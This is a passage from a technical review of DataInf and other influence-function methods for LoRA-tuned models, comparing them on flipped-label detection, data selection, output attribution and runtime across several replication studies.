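| Full inverse, no compression | 0.832 | 0.794 | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.81 | not run |
| DataInf | 0.789 | 0.753 | 0.723 | 0.934 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dot product | 0.687 | 0.639 | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| LiSSA | 0.665 | 0.498 | 0.578 | 0.509 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Dropout | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.935 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

These results support the original ones. DataInf is well ahead of the dot product. On average it nearly matches the full inverse, but only because of SST-2, since it's behind on the other three tasks. Dropout has a small lead over DataInf, but some of the results vary a lot between runs. On SST-2 at rank 8, for example, both methods have standard deviations of about 0.19.

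Dropout's success also suggests that randomly flipped labels are fairly easy to detect. If 16 randomly chosen gradient entries are enough to detect them well, then a good AUC doesn't require an accurate approximation to the full influence calculation.

Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for DataInf. Their HyperINF method inverts a matrix $A$ by Schulz's iteration, which starts from a rough guess $X$ for the inverse and repeatedly replaces $X$ with $X(2I - AX)$. Each step squares the error $I - AX$, so the iteration converges quickly if the first guess gives an error with norm below 1. If $A$ is the number 0.5 and the first guess is 1, the sequence is 1, 1.5, 1.875, 1.992. Schulz's iteration reaches 1.875 in two steps, while LiSSA takes three.

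Schulz's iteration reached a low error at every size in the synthetic test with random vectors, where DataInf's error grew with dimension. But it multiplies whole matrices, which takes a lot of computation for a LoRA layer, so HyperINF uses a smaller matrix whose size doesn't depend on the LoRA rank. This is justified if the columns of each gradient matrix are independent and identically distributed with zero mean, but Zhang and Amiri say that this assumption often fails in practice. Because HyperINF computes an accurate inverse of a different matrix, a better detection score for HyperINF doesn't show that DataInf failed because of its approximation error.

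For the detection test, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large at rank 16 with a variant of LoRA that rescales the added matrices. They again flipped 20% of the labels, used six GLUE tasks, and ran each with three random seeds. Instead of AUC, they counted the share of flipped labels near the top of each ranking:

| Method | Flipped labels found in the top 20% | Flipped labels found in the top 40% |
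|---|---|---|
| HyperINF | 57.7% | 71.9% |
| DataInf | 51.7% | 61.1% |
| Dot product | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| LiSSA | 36.4% | 46.0% |
| Random order | 20% | 40% |

DataInf's lead over the dot product in the top 20% comes mostly from SST-2, where it found 75% of the flipped labels and the dot product found 67%. On the other five tasks, the average lead is less than one percentage point. It isn't clear why this gap is much smaller than the one Zhang and Amiri found at rank 8. The higher rank could be the cause, but the LoRA variant, the adapted matrices and some of the tasks also differed.

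The second column is discouraging for someone checking labels by hand. In a set of 4,500 examples with 900 flipped labels, inspecting the top 900 by DataInf score would find about 465 errors at these average rates, compared with 180 in a random sample. The next 900 would contain only about 85, fewer than the 109 expected from a random sample of what remained. Some flipped labels must therefore have scores that make them look helpful. This could happen if the model predicts "yes" too often on the validation set. The validation gradient would then make training examples labeled "no" look helpful, including those that should be labeled "yes". After the first fifth of the list, it may be better to fix the errors found so far, retrain and score again.

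### Runtimes

Kwon and colleagues timed the methods on 4,500 QQP examples. Computing exact influence took 11,279 seconds, LiSSA took 70 and DataInf took 13. On average over the four tasks, DataInf was 5.5 times faster than LiSSA and 1,149.6 times faster than exact influence. The dot product was faster than DataInf.

DataInf's speedup over exact influence depends a lot on the setup. In Zhang and Amiri's rank-2 tests, computing the full inverse took 319 to 418 seconds, only 33 to 42 times as long as DataInf. At rank 4, the cubic scaling of inversion time would bring the ratio to a few hundred. The rest of the difference is probably due to code or hardware. Dropout took 4 to 5 seconds at either rank, while DataInf took 8 to 10 seconds at rank 2 and 11 to 14 at rank 8.

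Zhou and colleagues found that HyperINF was slightly faster than DataInf on an A100 GPU and that LiSSA took about four times as long as either. On a CPU, DataInf was the fastest of the three and HyperINF was the slowest.

Most of these differences are too small to matter for a dataset of this size. The times reported by Zhang and Amiri and by Zhou and colleagues cover only multiplying the inverse matrix by a vector. Computing the training gradients, which every method here needs, can easily take longer than the 13 seconds Kwon and colleagues report for DataInf.

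### Human labeling errors

Random flips are probably easier to detect than real errors. A random flip is as likely to affect an obvious example as a hard one, so many flipped labels contradict what the model has learned from similar examples. People tend to mislabel ambiguous examples, and they make the same mistake repeatedly. If annotators often mark sarcastic reviews as positive, the model can learn to do the same, so the wrong labels have a low loss and small gradients. If the same annotators labeled the validation set, those wrong labels can look helpful, because training on them lowers the validation loss.

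Chhabra and colleagues tested several methods on real labeling errors in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two sets of 50,000 small images labeled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. CIFAR-10N has three versions. In the first, each label is the majority vote of three annotators, and 9% are wrong. The second uses one annotator's labels, of which 17% are wrong, and the third uses the worst of the three labels for each image, of which 40% are wrong. CIFAR-100N also has 40% wrong labels. For each method, the researchers trained a ResNet-34 image classifier, removed the 5% of training examples that the method ranked as most harmful, retrained, and measured accuracy on correctly labeled test images.

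Their own proposal treats harmful examples as outliers among the training gradients. Its simplest forms remove the examples with the largest gradients, measured by length or by the sum of absolute entries. They also tested self-confidence, which needs no gradients and flags examples where the model gives the recorded label a low probability.

| Examples removed by | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong |
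|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| DataInf | 91.46 | 90.05 | 83.40 | 60.70 |
| Dot product | 91.47 | 89.98 | 83.38 | 60.73 |
| Self-confidence | 91.38 | 90.09 | 83.65 | 60.51 |
| Gradient length | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 | 61.40 |
| Sum of absolute gradient entries | 91.86 | 90.66 | 84.20 | 60.32 |

All the methods improved accuracy, but DataInf and the dot product were nearly equal throughout. Chhabra and colleagues also varied the share of CIFAR-10N examples removed, from 2.5% to 12.5%. Across the 15 combinations of noise level and share removed, DataInf did better in 6 and the dot product in 9. Self-confidence did about as well as both. DataInf took about 4 seconds and the dot product 0.3 seconds.

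However, the experiment was not well suited to testing DataInf. It didn't use LoRA, and it computed influence on the noisy training set instead of a clean validation set. The average training gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss, so near convergence it may contain little useful signal. Removing 5% of the data also can't fix much when 40% of the labels are wrong. Still, these results give little reason to choose DataInf over a simple confidence check for image labels.

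In a smaller test, Chhabra and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a 50,000-image subset of ImageNet. Accuracy was 51.5% after trimming with DataInf, 51.0% after trimming with the dot product, and 49.2% with no trimming. DataInf took 182 seconds and the dot product took 24.

### Selecting data for retraining

Influence scores can also help choose a better training set. Kwon and colleagues kept the 70% of examples with the most helpful scores from their noisy GLUE datasets and retrained from scratch. The subsets chosen by DataInf generally gave higher accuracy than those chosen by the dot product or LiSSA. They also gave higher accuracy than the full dataset on every task except MRPC, and accuracy usually peaked within the first three epochs. But 20% of the labels were wrong, so a method could do well just by putting most of the mislabeled examples in the discarded 30%. The test is therefore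 weak evidence of how well a method chooses among correctly labeled examples.

Chhabra and colleagues repeated this experiment over three runs, again computing influence on the training set. Their outlier method came first on three tasks. On MRPC it tied with a version of LiSSA that scores each example's influence on its own loss.

Zhang and Amiri tested selection on data without added label errors, training all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA. For an image classifier, they removed the 35% of examples with the most influence, expecting accuracy to drop. It fell from 78.8% to 63.9% with DataInf, 65.5% with the dot product and 62.3% with Dropout. Removing the same number at random left it at 74.1%. They also trained GPT-2, a small language model, on only the most influential news articles and measured perplexity, where lower is better. With 20% of the articles, perplexity was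 16.87 for DataInf, 16.90 for the dot product and 17.05 for random choice. With 5%, it was 18.04 for DataInf, worse than the 17.43 for random choice.

Zhou and colleagues used LoRA at rank 64 to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on four reasoning datasets. Training on the best 20% of the data by DataInf score gave an average accuracy of 47.1%, compared with 46.9% for the dot product, 48.1% for HyperINF and 46.1% for random selection. But on three of the four datasets, every method scored close to chance. On PIQA, for example, where guessing would score about 50%, DataInf's selection gave 52.7%. Zhou and colleagues also selected training data for a model that answers questions about images. With 5% of the data, DataInf beat random selection by 1.4 points and the dot product by 1.1. With 20%, it matched random selection and did slightly worse than the dot product.

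## Finding the examples behind an output, and choosing a method

To find out why a fine-tuned model gave a particular answer, a user can treat the prompt and answer as one test example and use DataInf to score every training example against it. The most negative scores belong to the training examples that did most to make the answer likely. The test example needs to contain the answer the model actually gave, even if it was wrong, because scoring the correct answer instead finds examples that would help the model get the question right.

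### The original retrieval test

Kwon and colleagues tested this kind of search on held-out examples with known answers. They built three datasets for Llama-2-13B-chat, each with ten task types and 90 training examples per type. In one dataset, the model transforms a sentence, for example by reversing the word order or replacing every vowel with an asterisk. The other two contain simple math word problems, one with a reasoning step before the answer and one without. For each test example, they took the 90 training examples with the most negative scores and computed recall, the share with the same task type as the test example.

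DataInf ran the same test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text. One dataset had 200 training images in each of three styles (cartoon, pixel art and line sketch). The other had three training images of each of 31 subjects, such as a particular dog.

| Task | Recall, random order | Recall, dot product | Recall, DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | 0.100 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
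| Math without reasoning | 0.100 | 0.258 | 0.999 |
| Math with reasoning | 0.100 | 0.258 | 0.996 |
| Image styles | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.687 |
| Image subjects | 0.032 | 0.210 | 0.315 |

DataInf does better in every comparison, and the gap on math is very large. The dot product's recall on math has a standard deviation of 0.388 across test examples, so it probably did very well on a few problem types and failed on most of the others. This could happen if a few types have large gradients that put their examples near the top of every list. The data also suit DataInf's correction, because problems of the same type share a template and differ only in the numbers.

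However, sharing a task type is only a proxy for influence, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. In three of the ten math types (hours read, garden area and money saved), the answer is the product of two numbers, so a garden problem may well help the model with a savings problem, but the test counts it as a miss. A method that measured influence perfectly might therefore score below 0.999. The test also counts near-copies as hits, although deleting one of 90 would probably change the model very little.

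The types are also easy to recognize from the text alone, because each sentence transformation has its own chatbot name in the prompt, and the image prompts contain either the name of the style or a code unique to the subject. An ordinary text search would probably do well on most of these tasks.

### Replications that disagree

Chhabra and colleagues repeated the three language tests on the same model and got nearly the same results. On math without reasoning, recall was 0.993 for DataInf and 0.241 for the dot product.

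*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports very different results with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Mistral chat models. The experiments used the official DataInf code with its recommended settings. On the sentence task, DataInf's top-ranked example had the right type only 39% of the time on Llama and 32% on Mistral.

They also tested representation similarity, which needs no gradients. It runs each example through the model, takes the final layer's activation vector at the last token, and ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their vector and the test example's. The training example it ranked first had the right type 100% of the time on both models.

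The share of the top 90 with the right type is the closest match to Kwon and colleagues' recall:

| Study and model | Sentences, dot product | Sentences, DataInf | Math with reasoning, dot product | Math with reasoning, DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, Llama-2-13B | 98.5% | 99.7% | 25.8% | 99.6% |
| Chhabra and colleagues, Llama-2-13B | 98.2% | 99.6% | 22.6% | 99.0% |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 12.6% | 24.4% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
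| Li and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 21.1% | 74.9% | 68.0% |

The dot product finds sentence types but misses math types in the first two studies, and finds math types but misses sentence types in the third. DataInf's large advantage on math disappears in the third study because the dot product does so much better on math there.

In another test, Li and colleagues used 20 harmful examples and 230 benign ones. For harmful outputs, the example DataInf ranked highest was harmful only 7% of the time on Llama and 10% on Mistral, about as often as a random pick. With representation similarity, the top example was harmful over 95% of the time. The researchers also retrained the models on the examples each method ranked highest. The examples ranked highest by representation similarity made better training sets for the sentence task and an emotion-recognition task, while all the methods did about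 equally well on math.

### Three explanations for the poor results

Li and colleagues first blame approximation error. They argue that when the Hessian's rank is much lower than the number of parameters, the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so influence reduces to a dot product. But their proof uses a series that converges only if the largest eigenvalue is smaller than the damping. The argument also fails for the gradient second-moment matrix. Training gradients lie entirely in the directions where that matrix is nonzero, so the scores don't depend on the many directions where its damped inverse looks like the identity.

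DataInf often stays close to the dot product, mainly because its correction is limited. Li and colleagues also suggest that DataInf's earlier success on math probably came from matching gradients. This is hard to reconcile with the original table, where matching gradients alone gave a recall of 0.258, or with the replication by Chhabra and colleagues.

They also suggest uncertain convergence as a cause. As fine-tuning continued, the accuracy of DataInf and the dot product was unstable, rising and falling closely together, while representation similarity stayed accurate. This is a problem for anyone using a single checkpoint. But convergence can't be the whole explanation, because the same training procedure gave good results on math.

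Their most fundamental objection is that changes in parameters don't correspond to changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama on benign data and fine-tuning it on harmful data both moved its parameters a distance of 0.13, but the model complied with about 0.5% of harmful requests after the benign data and 91% after the harmful data. However, an influence score multiplies the parameter change by the test gradient, so it depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. The two fine-tuned models ended up 0.18 apart, which is almost exactly the distance between two moves of 0.13 at right angles. The directions were therefore very different, and a test gradient could in principle distinguish them.

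None of this explains why the studies disagree. Li and colleagues used smaller models, a LoRA rank of 4 instead of 8, and early stopping with at most 10 epochs on these tasks instead of 25. The lower rank should have helped DataInf if anything, but the shorter training or the different models could have contributed to the disagreement.

Another possible cause is how Li and colleagues ranked the scores. Kwon and colleagues put the most negative scores first, while Li and colleagues write that a larger absolute value means more influence. If they ranked by absolute value, examples that strongly raise the test loss would appear alongside those that strongly lower it. An example that teaches the model to reverse a sentence could well make it worse at capitalizing one, so ranking this way could seriously damage the results on the sentence task.

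But Chhabra and colleagues also describe their AUC calculation as using absolute values, and they reproduced the original results. Ranking by absolute value also can't easily explain why the dot product did so much better on math. The disagreement is unresolved, but computing both rankings from the same scores, and then repeating the comparison at 7 and 13 billion parameters, could settle this part of it with little effort.

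### Other methods that scale

Several other methods are designed to keep more of the information in the inverse matrix. One of them, EK-FAC, uses the fact that a linear layer's gradient for one token is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. It treats these two parts as uncorrelated, so it can approximate the layer's large matrix with two small ones, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. It then corrects the eigenvalues using actual gradients. For a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix, this means storing two matrices of that size instead of one with about a trillion entries.

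EK-FAC can be used on LoRA-tuned models, although Kwon and colleagues suggest it might not apply. Each LoRA matrix is itself a linear layer, and Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran EK-FAC on such models in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*.

TRAK makes every gradient much shorter by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves dot products. The matrix that needs inverting is then small enough to invert directly. LoGra and TrackStar project each layer's inputs and output gradients separately, which takes far less memory than using one huge random matrix. All three can store the shortened training gradients, so handling a new test example only requires computing its gradient and comparing it with the stored ones.

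Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compress the stored gradients further and approximate the inverse using only the largest directions in the training gradients. If $V$ contains those directions and $\sigma_j$ is the singular value for direction $j$, their approximate inverse simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2+\lambda}\right)V^\top\right).$$

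This has the same form as DataInf, a dot product minus a correction. But LoRIF can shrink every retained direction almost to zero, while DataInf can do this for at most one. LoRIF retained up to 16,384 directions per layer in one test.

That test used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with about 233,000 training examples and 487 test examples. Li, Le and colleagues measured LDS, the rank correlation with the outputs of retrained models. These are the results for the largest stored gradients they tried, along with EK-FAC and representation similarity:

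| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| Dot product, projected gradients | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Representation similarity | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

Representation similarity found the right task type every time in tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, but here it is almost useless for predicting what happens after retraining. This is strong evidence that finding similar examples and finding influential ones are different problems. Approximating the inverse matrix well also seems to matter a lot, since LoGra scores more than five times as high as the dot product while using the same storage.

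DataInf was not in this comparison. Its results would probably be closer to those of the dot product than to those of LoGra if the gradients spread over many directions. The experiment also trained all the parameters of a small model instead of only LoRA parameters.

EK-FAC takes 20 hours because it recomputes the training gradients instead of storing them. LoRIF reached an LDS of 0.139 with 4.1 GiB of storage, while LoGra needed 35.9 GiB to reach 0.137. Li, Le and colleagues also ran LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

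### Benchmarks that include DataInf, and some that don't

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested DataInf on two models with about a billion parameters. In one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 benign ones and ranked the training data by its influence on other unsafe examples. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score below 0.01. In a harder version, they added safe refusals of similar requests to the benign data.

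In another task, they looked for the training examples that taught the model a false fact, such as one that replaces Microsoft with Google. This prevents a method from succeeding just by matching the words of the original fact. These are their results for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, with refusals added | Facts, recall in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
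| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.573 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | 0.475 |
| Dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.465 |

DataInf performs almost the same as the dot product on all three measures. Gradient cosine, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two gradients, does much better than either. This suggests that long training gradients are a bigger problem on these tasks than leaving out the inverse matrix. LESS also uses a cosine, after adjusting the gradients with statistics from the optimizer. Dividing each DataInf score by the length of the training gradient would be easy too, though Jiao and colleagues did not test this.

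They left DataInf out of their 8-billion-parameter tests, saying it did not scale to that size in their setup. The obstacle was probably memory or the implementation, because they did run the dot product, which needs the same training gradients, at that size. Kwon and colleagues also ran DataInf on a 13-billion-parameter model, though with a smaller dataset.

A dedicated classifier may be better for finding unsafe data. WildGuard, a language model trained to detect unsafe content, scored 0.827 without the refusals and 0.817 with them.

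Yu and colleagues show how much these comparisons depend on the data. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, and tested whether each method could find the training documents for each fact. Representation similarity did poorly throughout. BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, did well because the invented names were distinctive. Most of the gradient methods did poorly, and EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50.

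They didn't include DataInf, but they traced much of the failure to a problem that DataInf shares. If the model predicts a token with probability $p$, the token's gradient under the usual cross-entropy loss is $1-p$ times its gradient under an alternative loss, the negative log-odds $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. A token the model has learned to predict with 99% confidence therefore keeps only 1% of that gradient, and it may be the token that states the fact. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes its gradient further.

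In one setting, switching to negative log-odds and averaging the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the dot product's recall from 0.01 to 1.00. Both changes should be possible with DataInf, because its score is the dot product of a fixed vector with a training gradient, and that gradient is a sum over tokens.

Two software papers compare other methods but didn't test DataInf. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, found that TRAK generally did best on neural networks across image, text and music tasks. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe a newer library that can capture gradients during an ordinary training run. Instead of using LDS, they replayed training with individual examples left out and measured the change in loss. On GPT-2, a method that follows each example's effect through the optimizer's later updates reached a rank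 correlation of 0.845 with those changes. Replaying training tests influence much more directly than checking whether a method finds examples of the same type, but they used only 512 training sequences and one epoch.

None of these benchmarks includes an image generator like Stable Diffusion, so they provide little evidence about whether DataInf would keep its advantage on image styles.

### When to use DataInf

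DataInf is a reasonable choice for a LoRA-tuned model with a few thousand training examples and a small number of outputs to explain. Once the user has the training gradients, it takes little more computation than the dot product, and it may do much better when the examples share a template. It is also a sensible first attempt before trying a method that needs more computation. LoGra or LoRIF is probably better for repeated searches over a large dataset because both store compressed gradients. EK-FAC may be worth the extra time for a smaller number of important questions.

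Several baselines are worth running alongside DataInf. The dot product and gradient cosine need almost no extra compute because they use the same gradients. Representation similarity and BM25 also need little compute, and they show how much of the result comes from similar content or wording. If the goal is to find the document that states a fact, BM25 may be enough.

Some problems are visible in the rankings themselves:

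- The same few training examples appear near the top for unrelated outputs. They probably have long gradients, and dividing by gradient length may help.
- DataInf and the dot product give almost the same order. The correction is then doing very little, and an accurate inverse might give a different answer.
- The top examples change a lot between nearby checkpoints or with small changes in damping.
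- Examples that teach the opposite behavior rank as helpful. Jiao and colleagues found that attribution methods often mistook safe refusals for the source of unsafe outputs.

A good ranking can still fail to identify what caused an output, so it's best to test it by removing the top-ranked examples, fine-tuning again, and checking whether the output becomes less likely. The result should be compared with the results of removing the same number of random examples and of removing the top examples by representation similarity. Removing a group is more informative than removing a single example, because near-copies of a removed example can make up for its absence. With LoRA and a few thousand examples, each run should take fairly little compute, and repeating the runs with several random seeds will show how much of the change is noise.

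If even that takes too much compute, the user can add a few examples containing an invented fact to the training data, fine-tune the model, and check whether DataInf finds them. If DataInf fails on this easy case, the user has good reason not to trust it on harder ones.
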